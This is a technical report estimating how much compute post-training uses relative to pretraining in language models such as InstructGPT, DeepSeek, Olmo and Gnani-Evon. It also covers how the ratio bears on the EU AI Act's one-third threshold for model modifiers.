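# Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute in open and frontier language models

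## Training stages and the units of compute

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that its behaviour depends on. The first stage, pretraining, is usually the longest. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large text collection, and in doing so acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world. Post-training, which covers all later stages, turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers some questions, declines others and, in recent systems, works through problems at length before replying.

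Each stage uses compute, the arithmetic that processors carry out during training. The post-training share is a model's post-training compute divided by its pretraining compute, written as a percentage. At a share of 2 percent, a developer who used 100 units of compute for pretraining used 2 more to turn the result into an assistant.

### From random weights to a base model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the data, code and training logs of its Olmo models, so their training is convenient to follow from start to finish. The weights begin as random numbers, and at that point the model produces only gibberish. For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

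Pretraining uses text, mostly web pages but also academic papers and code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens.

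Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but uses a much smaller selection of data, rich in good web documents, mathematics, code and question-answering, to fill gaps left by the bulk text. Walsh and colleagues report that this stage took 5 to 10 percent of the compute used to train the OLMo 2 base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers made two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting models. They then trained the merged model on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, so that it could handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Together, these runs added roughly 5 percent to the original 5.5 trillion tokens and produced the base model.

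The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training. Some of the compute used to make an assistant is therefore counted as pretraining and missing from the post-training share. The amount is small in this case, since all of mid-training was only a few percent of the base model's training compute.

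### From a base model to an assistant

A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009, as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, the Allen Institute's post-trained model from the same family, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

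Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. It takes example prompts and the answers the model should give, and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. The resulting model has learned the question-and-answer format and will usually do what a prompt asks. The number of examples can be modest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that SFT for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the standard recipe, used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers written by hired labelers.

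Preference optimization trains a model on judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. It shifts the model toward the preferred kind of answer and away from the rejected kind, which shapes the assistant's tone, format and caution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements, then train the assistant to score well on it. Early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for this second step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the compared answers, without a separate reward model. Much safety training happens at this stage. Lambert names safety as an early and popular use of RLHF, which developers used to make models harmless while keeping them helpful.

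The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. The program scores them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. RLVR produces or strengthens a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

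In reinforcement learning, the model must generate the text it learns from (its rollouts), a step that SFT and DPO don't require during the training run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its 2026 model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Generating rollouts accounted for 43.8 percent of that cost, grading them for 12.7 percent, and training on the results for 43.5 percent. Longer reasoning produces longer rollouts, which raises the cost of this stage per problem.

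### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

The basic unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Totals for large models reach 10^24 FLOP or more, so OpenAI's papers of the early 2020s used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

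Engineers more often record compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour, however much computation it does in that time. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the processor's peak speed and the utilization, the fraction of that peak the job achieves.

The Olmo 3 figures can be used to convert GPU-hours to FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues measured 1,960 tokens a second on each Nvidia H100 processor while training the 32-billion-parameter model, at about 41 percent utilization. That is 7.1 million tokens an hour. A common rule of thumb counts 6 FLOP per parameter for every training token, or 192 billion FLOP per token for this model. One GPU-hour therefore provides about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and one petaflop/s-day takes about 64 GPU-hours, compared with 26 at the processor's full rated speed.

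In the same run, training took about a quarter more GPU-hours than the token count and processing speed imply. At 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, 5.5 trillion tokens need about 780,000 GPU-hours. The actual schedule was 9.5 days on 512 GPUs followed by 35 days on 1,024, or about 980,000 GPU-hours. The difference reflects crashes, restarts and other problems that kept the cluster below full speed. It should be counted in the model's cost, but a FLOP total computed from the token count omits it. Post-training can widen the gap between GPU-hours and FLOP, because GPUs that generate text tend to spend more of their time waiting for data from memory than GPUs that train on existing text.

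Dollar figures for training are usually GPU-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report", which describes a large Chinese open model, multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour to reach its well-known figure of $5.576 million. Ettinger and colleagues used the same price to estimate that 56 days on their 1,024-processor cluster cost $2.75 million. These figures depend on the rental price as much as on the amount of training, so readers need the hourly price to convert them back into compute.

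Calendar time is the weakest measure of post-training's relative compute. Post-training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 9 days, or 19 percent of the roughly 47 days spent on pretraining and mid-training, but those 9 days include repeated trial runs, evaluations and time lost to an unstable cluster. The DPO jobs also ran on 64 processors each, while most of pretraining used 1,024.

### The question

In 2022, turning a base model into an assistant took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the SFT run of their largest InstructGPT model and 60 for the RLHF run, together less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, its base model. Two years later, the share could be even smaller. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training in a total of 2.788 million, or under 0.2 percent.

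Post-training's share of compute then rose. Lambert estimates about 5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, based on 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and roughly 2.8 million for the base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. In February 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining that model. Both companies are describing their own products, and DeepSeek gives only a lower bound. Even so, differences in accounting can't explain an increase from 0.2 percent to over 100 percent.

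Most of that growth went into reasoning, coding and tool use. Composer is a coding model, and the twentyfold increase went toward its coding ability. A large post-training share is therefore very weak evidence of how much compute goes into safety post-training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, resist manipulation and stay within its instructions. That part may have stayed as small as it was in 2022, or it may have grown too.

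Current practice makes it hard to separate the compute used for safety training from the compute used for reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combines reasoning, tool use and what it calls human alignment. Fixed rules score the reasoning and tool-use tasks, while a reward model scores general tasks using a rubric for each prompt. All of these tasks share the same processors at the same time, so a total for the stage doesn't show how much compute each task used. We therefore need to establish how much compute each post-training method uses relative to pretraining, and whether safety training is still a small fraction when reasoning is counted separately.

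The ratio matters first because it affects who can afford to align a model. Pretraining a large model costs millions of dollars in processor time. Once a developer releases the base model's weights, others can start from them and pay only for post-training, as the Allen Institute did with Tülu 3. At 1 or 2 percent of the cost of pretraining, a university or small company can decide how a capable model should behave, at least for models of moderate size. If good safety training came to cost 10 percent as much as pretraining, or as much as pretraining itself, only the few firms that can afford pretraining could make that decision.

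The compute that post-training requires also affects what developers choose to do. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that makes a model perform worse on other tasks. A large compute bill could similarly deter a developer under pressure to release a model.

A small share can understate the compute that post-training took, because it usually covers only the final run, which produced the released model. Lambert estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Repeating a recipe that someone else has already developed takes much less.

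Using little compute also doesn't show that the training worked. InstructGPT took little compute to train, and labelers preferred its largest version to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but its safety results were much weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful language, the models produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's answers were considerably more toxic than GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and thought their greatest limitation was perhaps that in most cases they followed the user's instructions even where that could cause harm.

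## How to calculate the share

Developers often report pretraining and post-training in different units, such as tokens for pretraining and GPU-hours for post-training. A technical report may also give GPU-hours for both but leave out failed runs. To calculate the share, a reader has to convert the figures into a common unit and decide which runs to count.

### From tokens to FLOP

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication by matrices of weights. For each token, the processor multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A forward pass, the computation from input to prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token in a model with N parameters, or 2ND FLOP over D tokens.

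Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. It goes through the layers in reverse order. At each layer it computes how the prediction error depends on that layer's weights, which the program needs for the update, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the calculation for the preceding layer needs. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so together they cost 4N FLOP per token. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. It takes 2 million FLOP per token going forward and 4 million going back. For the whole model:

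training compute ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

GPT-3 is a good check on the rule because OpenAI published its compute. The model has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 converts this to about 3,646 petaflop/s-days, almost exactly the 3,640 that Ouyang and colleagues report.

SFT trains the same model in the same way as pretraining, so its compute is also 6ND. N cancels when we divide by pretraining compute, so the share is the ratio of SFT tokens to pretraining tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, 10 billion tokens of SFT come to 0.1 percent, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 400 billion. If SFT makes three passes over its data, each token counts three times.

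The FLOP per token depend on the training method. Generating a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token, and training on it takes another 6N. A reinforcement learning run that trains once on every rollout therefore uses at least 8N FLOP per generated token, plus the compute for grading. PPO and DPO also run additional models over the same text.

D has to include every token the model processes. SFT usually trains only on the answers, but the model must still process the prompts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes Gnani-Evon-v3.3, Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. Its last stage of SFT processed 80.5 billion token positions, of which roughly 15 billion were answer tokens the model learned to predict. Using the smaller number would understate the compute by a factor of about five.

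The 6ND rule omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, and which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept the rule for large dense models, in which every weight works on every token. They count a model as large if its parameter count is well above one twelfth of its context length, which is true of practically every language model. In the usual transformer design, however, attention takes up a major part of the compute once the text is longer than about twelve times the model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token.

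According to its training logs, Gnani-Evon used 22.8 billion FLOP per token on sequences of 8,192 tokens and 40.9 billion on sequences of 131,072. A token of long-context training or long-form SFT can therefore take nearly twice as much compute as a token of ordinary pretraining, in which case the ratio of token counts understates the share.

### Active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of weight blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. Because the other experts do no arithmetic for that token, N must be the number of active parameters, those used to process one token.

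Gnani-Evon has 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to six of 128 experts, plus one that processes every token. The rule gives 19.9 billion FLOP per token with active parameters, a little below the 22.8 billion in the logs. Using all parameters gives 190 billion, more than eight times the logged figure.

This mistake cancels out if it affects both the pretraining and post-training figures. But if a reader computed pretraining from tokens and post-training from GPU-hours, the share would come out about eight times too small.

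### GPU-hours and FLOP can disagree

Utilization is usually the least certain number in a conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP. The European Commission's estimate for one language model assumes 50 percent utilization over 370,000 H100 GPU-hours, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The result would be 5.4 × 10^23 at the 41 percent measured for Olmo 3, and 3.3 × 10^23 at the 25 percent that Gnani.AI logged in most of its continued pretraining. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30 percent in such estimates, and a wrong guess at utilization alone can cause a larger one.

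Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because GPUs lose time waiting for memory during generation. In training, a GPU fetches a block of weights once and applies it to thousands of tokens, but generation produces each answer one token at a time, and the GPU has to fetch the weights again at every step. Raj and colleagues measured 1,165 tokens per second when one H200 GPU answered 16 requests at once. At 2N FLOP per token, that is less than 1 percent of the GPU's peak speed, while training the same model reached 25 to 32 percent.

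A reinforcement learning job can generate far more than 16 answers at a time, so its utilization should be higher than this. Xiaomi's costs for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, split almost evenly between generating rollouts and training on them, allow a rough comparison with training. If the company trained once on every rollout, generation used a third as many FLOP as training for about the same money, which implies about a third of the utilization.

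In a made-up example, a developer pretrains a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using H100 processors with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. In reinforcement learning, the model generates 50 billion tokens and trains on each once. Grading uses no compute.

| Step | FLOP | Utilization | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.0 × 10^22 | 40% | 42,100 |
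| Generating rollouts | 1.0 × 10^21 | 5% | 5,600 |
| Training on rollouts | 3.0 × 10^21 | 40% | 2,100 |
| Post-training share | 6.7% | | 18% |

The same run's share is 6.7 percent measured in FLOP and 18 percent measured in GPU-hours. If generation reached a third of training's utilization, as the Xiaomi figures suggest, the share in GPU-hours would be 10 percent.

Software can also change the GPU-hours a run takes without changing its FLOP. When Gnani.AI stored most of the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16, throughput on the same H200 rose from 1,165 to 2,135 tokens per second. Each token took the same number of operations but 45 percent less GPU time. GPU-hours are closer to what a developer pays, so they suit questions about cost, while FLOP are better for comparing runs on different hardware.

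Converting a reinforcement learning total properly requires knowing how it divides among generation, training and grading. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, recommend that developers publish this breakdown along with the total. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems under fixed FLOP budgets and varied how the budget was divided. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs that scored best with simple rule-based rewards used about 72 percent of the budget to update the model. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, the best runs used about 44 percent for updates, partly because the grader used some of the budget. The experiments covered one model family with few repetitions, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the results show that two runs with equal FLOP totals can contain very different amounts of training.

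### What belongs in the ratio

Mid-training uses little compute compared with pretraining but can use a lot compared with post-training. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining, 5 on mid-training and 2 on post-training. If mid-training counts as pretraining, the share is 2 divided by 105, or 1.9 percent. If it counts as post-training, the share is 7 percent. In this report, mid-training counts as pretraining because it is part of making the base model.

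The same rule should determine which runs count in the numerator and the denominator. It is consistent to compare the final post-training run with the final pretraining run, or to compare all post-training runs with all pretraining runs, experiments included. The second ratio is likely to be higher, because a post-training run uses little enough compute that developers can repeat it at full size many times, while they have to test most pretraining ideas on small models. Dividing the compute for all post-training experiments by the compute for a single pretraining run mixes the two methods and exaggerates the share.

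Compute used to generate data is harder to assign. Much SFT data now comes from other language models, and writing an answer takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the size of the model that writes it. If a dense model with 400 billion parameters writes answers for one with 8 billion, each token takes about 17 times as much compute to write as to train on once. Anyone can then reuse the answers, so it would be odd to count all of that compute toward the first model trained on them. Most published totals leave out data generation, and a reader who includes it should also include the compute used to generate synthetic text for pretraining.

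The largest distortion comes from leaving out pretraining done by another developer. A company that starts from someone else's base model knows its own GPU-hours and may publish only those.

### The ledger of an Indic model

Gnani.AI started from the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. It added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary so that the model could write Indian scripts in fewer pieces, briefly trained the new entries, and continued pretraining on 1.27 trillion tokens of English and Indic text. SFT and reinforcement learning followed. Raj and colleagues give these GPU-hours for the released model:

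| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the new vocabulary entries | 139 |
| Continued pretraining, broad mixture | 25,147 |
| Continued pretraining, high-quality data | 4,988 |
| Continued pretraining, long documents | 4,977 |
| SFT | 17,205 |
| Reinforcement learning | 763 |

SFT and reinforcement learning together took 17,968 GPU-hours, or 51 percent of the roughly 35,000 spent on continued pretraining. That share is unusually high for a recipe made up almost entirely of SFT because the table omits the training done before Gnani.AI started working on the model, which gave the model most of its knowledge.

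The denominator has to include NVIDIA's original pretraining run. Gnani.AI's GPUs each handled 10,826 tokens per second in the broad stage, and at that speed a trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 25,700 GPU-hours. The small models in the European Commission's annex trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens, so the next table uses 10 trillion and 25 trillion for NVIDIA's run. It gives both companies' compute in H200 GPU-hours.

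| Calculation | NVIDIA's run left out | 10 trillion tokens | 25 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and reinforcement learning ÷ all pretraining | 51% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| The same, with the high-quality and long-document stages moved to post-training | 110% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| All of Gnani.AI's training ÷ NVIDIA's pretraining | – | 21% | 8.3% |

The figures all come from the same ledger and range from under 3 percent to 110 percent. The first row with NVIDIA's run included is the right one for comparing with other models, because it divides post-training compute by all the pretraining compute that went into the model. The last row shows how much compute a company needs to adapt an existing model to new languages.

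This time, GPU-hours give a lower share than FLOP. SFT took 49 percent as many GPU-hours as continued pretraining. Gnani.AI ran SFT on sequences of 131,072 tokens, at about 31 percent utilization, compared with 25 percent in the broad stage. Multiplying the hours by the logged speed gives roughly 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP for SFT and 3.1 × 10^22 for continued pretraining, a share of 62 percent. The SFT figure may be somewhat high because each sequence held many separate conversations, and the logs may have counted attention computation over the full length.

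The ledger covers only the stages that led to the released model. It leaves out tests, retries, discarded runs, experimental branches and the compute used to translate training data into Indian languages. Those omissions can be large compared with a small stage. For example, one test of the pretraining mixture used 120 billion tokens. At the speed of the broad stage, that test would have taken about four times as many GPU-hours as the reinforcement learning run.

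### One third in European law

A ratio of this kind also has a legal use. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. The Act doesn't state when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, but in its July 2025 guidelines the European Commission treats the company as one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

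The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, a company adapting a large model would reach the limit with much less training data than one adapting a small model.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP.

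Gnani.AI's training of Gnani-Evon took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 9 percent of the original compute if NVIDIA pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, and 22 percent if it used 10 trillion. Both are below the one-third threshold, which Gnani.AI would cross only if NVIDIA had used fewer than about 6.7 trillion tokens. Under the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, however, the same training would make Gnani.AI a provider. A modifier can therefore be better off with a reasonable estimate of the original compute than without one.

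The guidelines define compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights counts. For a model with systemic risk, the total also includes compute for other work that improves its capabilities, such as generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This total excludes several parts of post-training: evaluation, red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), failed experiments and the training of reward models. The annex doesn't mention rollouts. They resemble private synthetic data, so they probably belong in the broader total, but it is debatable whether generating them "directly" contributes to an update, as the narrower total requires.

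The one-third threshold applies only to a company that modifies another company's model. When a developer post-trains its own model, the Commission treats this as part of the same model's lifecycle and adds the compute to the total. The addition can push a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For example, a model pretrained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 1.08 × 10^25 with a post-training share of 20 percent.

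For most models, a modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold of a third. An InstructGPT-style recipe, at under 2 percent, is far below it. Cursor reports using more compute in post-training than in pretraining for Composer 1.5, and a company that did the same to another firm's model would use more than three times the threshold. But compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. InstructGPT changed GPT-3 markedly with under 2 percent, and a modifier who wanted to weaken a model's refusals might need no more. The guidelines call the criterion "indicative", which leaves room to judge such cases individually.

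The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission can revise them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and adds that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply, although those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to do so. Fines may remain rare at first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to hold more after August 2026.

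## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the InstructGPT figures

InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. A reconstruction from the training details in Ouyang and colleagues' appendix comes close to the reported compute. It also suggests that about four-fifths of the RLHF compute went to training on ordinary pretraining text rather than learning from human feedback. The developers mixed in this text so that the model wouldn't lose skills.

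### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, each starting from a GPT-3 model of the same size. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

For SFT, these labelers wrote answers to 12,725 prompts, most of which labelers had also written. The models trained on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, their predictions on held-out examples started to get worse (overfitting), but people still rated their answers higher after further passes.

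To train the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with a new output layer, which gives a single score for a prompt and answer instead of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

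Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score and 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the reward model processes each answer once and reuses its score in every pair that includes it, which keeps the compute low.

The last step uses PPO to train the assistant against the reward model. It needs prompts but no further human labels. OpenAI used 31,144 customer prompts and ran 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one answer, so the model answered each prompt about eight times. The reward for an answer y is:

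reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the SFT model. It compares the probability of the answer under the model in training, π, with its probability under π_SFT, a frozen copy from before PPO. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.09 points. Without such a penalty, the model can learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

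PPO alone made the models worse on several academic benchmarks. OpenAI therefore combined PPO with continued pretraining and called the method PPO-ptx. For every episode, the model also trained on eight examples from GPT-3's pretraining data. The models released as InstructGPT were trained with PPO-ptx.

### The cost of a PPO step

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the four models PPO uses: the actor (or policy), which is the assistant being trained; the frozen reference copy; the reward model; and the critic (or value model), which estimates the reward an answer will eventually receive. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model and continues to train during PPO.

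*ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for running RLHF efficiently, divides each iteration into six computations. The table gives the compute each one requires, where N, R and V are the parameter counts of the policy, reward model and value model.

| Computation | Purpose | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The policy writes an answer | 2N |
| Reference pass | Gives the answer's probability under the frozen copy | 2N |
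| Reward pass | Scores the finished answer | 2R |
| Value pass | Predicts the reward at each point in the answer | 2V |
| Policy update | Makes better-than-predicted answers more likely | 6N |
| Value update | Improves the predictions | 6V |

The total is:

PPO compute per token ≈ 10N + 2R + 8V

Prompt tokens go through the same models, so they take about as much compute as generated tokens. The formula assumes that the program trains once on each answer, as OpenAI's did, and saves the policy's token probabilities during generation. Many programs compute those probabilities again in a separate pass, which adds 2N.

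If all four models are the same size, the compute required is 20N FLOP per token, or 3.5 trillion FLOP for a 175-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI instead used reward and value models of 6 billion parameters, which reduces compute by 48 percent, to 1.81 trillion FLOP per token. This also nearly halves the number of parameters that the processors must hold in memory, from 700 billion to 362 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also chose the smaller size because they found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model.

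The time a PPO step takes isn't exactly proportional to its FLOP. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that a typical step took 582 seconds in a PPO run whose value model was as large as the policy. Generation took 181 of those seconds, the policy update 160 and the value update 151. Generation accounted for 11 percent of the FLOP but 31 percent of the time. Per FLOP, it took a little over three times as long as the policy update, in line with the factor of roughly three implied by Xiaomi's costs for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

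### Rebuilding the reported compute

Ouyang and colleagues give compute totals for two runs of the 175-billion-parameter model. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The last column of the table below is estimated from the token counts in their appendix.

| Run | Reported petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining | Rebuilt petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% | 5.1 |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.65% | 62 |
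| of which prompts and answers | – | – | 11 |
| of which pretraining text | – | – | 51 |
| Both runs | 64.9 | 1.78% | 67 |

The SFT figure is the simplest to check. Sixteen passes over 12,725 examples make 203,600 training sequences. If each fills the model's 2,048-token context, the run processes 417 million tokens, and the 6ND rule gives 5.1 petaflop/s-days. But the examples averaged only about 450 tokens, including the answer. Counting only those tokens gives 1.1 petaflop/s-days, so the reported figure probably includes the padding added to short sequences.

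For PPO, the same assumption gives 256,000 episodes of 2,048 tokens each, or 524 million tokens. At 1.81 trillion FLOP per token, processing them takes 11 petaflop/s-days. That is close to an upper limit, because OpenAI capped prompts and answers at about 1,000 tokens each. The average prompt had only 166 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues don't give an average answer length, but at 400 tokens per episode, this part of the run would have needed about 2 petaflop/s-days.

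The PPO-ptx run used eight pretraining examples per episode, or about 2 million in total. That is 4.2 billion tokens if each example fills the context, and training on them takes 51 petaflop/s-days. Adding the 11 petaflop/s-days for prompts and answers gives an estimated total of 62, within 4 percent of the reported 60. By this estimate, pretraining text accounted for about 82 percent of the run's compute.

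The result doesn't depend much on the assumed lengths. For each episode, the pretraining text takes eight times 6N FLOPs, or 48N, for every token in an example, while PPO takes about 10.3N for every token in the episode. The text would account for less than half the compute only if its examples were less than about a fifth as long as the episodes. Slow generation would reduce the text's share of the GPU-hours, but that share would still be about 77 percent if generation took three times as long per FLOP. OpenAI's generation software may have been slower than that in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain how they got 60, so the split remains an estimate.

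An earlier outside estimate was much lower. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put InstructGPT's fine-tuning at about 0.31 percent of pretraining compute, with 0.14 percent for SFT and 0.17 percent for reinforcement learning. They also assumed 2,048 tokens per sequence, but they counted only the training pass on each episode, leaving out generation, the reference pass and the pretraining text. Including generation and the reference pass raises reinforcement learning to about 0.3 percent. The pretraining text adds another 1.4 percent, which explains most of the gap between their estimate and OpenAI's total.

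### Compute outside the two runs

The 4.9 petaflop/s-days were for a 16-pass SFT run, whose model OpenAI used as a baseline. The 60 is the figure reported for PPO-ptx, which started from a different SFT model, trained for only two passes over the demonstrations with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. At full sequence length, that shorter SFT run would have taken about 0.7 petaflop/s-days. Training the released model therefore took closer to 1.7 percent of pretraining compute than 1.8 percent, unless the 60 already includes the shorter SFT run.

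The reported figures also leave out reward model training, but it took very little compute. Even with nine full-length answers for every prompt, one pass through a 6-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of a petaflop/s-day. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, lists 139 petaflop/s-days for pretraining the 6.7-billion-parameter version, from which the reward model started. OpenAI already had that model, so its pretraining doesn't count toward InstructGPT's compute, but a developer starting with only a large base model would need to find or train a smaller one to reduce compute in the same way.

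Trial runs probably made a larger difference. OpenAI tried five learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, for the 175-billion-parameter SFT baseline. If all five runs finished, they took about 25 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for a single run. OpenAI also tried three learning rates for the model that started PPO and varied the number of passes through the training data. Ouyang and colleagues write that the whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they give no total. Compute figures also exclude the hours that labelers spent writing and ranking answers.

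### The alignment tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs such as compute and labeling, and delays before release. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits Paul Christiano, one of the InstructGPT researchers, with popularizing the term.

PPO without pretraining text clearly reduced performance. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. Higher is better in every row.

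| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into PPO training (PPO-ptx) recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. The recovery was weaker when the prompt contained no solved examples, with GPT-3 scoring 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2.

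OpenAI tried to restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's benchmark scores without extra text by strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even 100 times the usual penalty didn't restore the scores, and the answers received much lower rewards. Adding pretraining text worked better, but when OpenAI doubled the number of episodes, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

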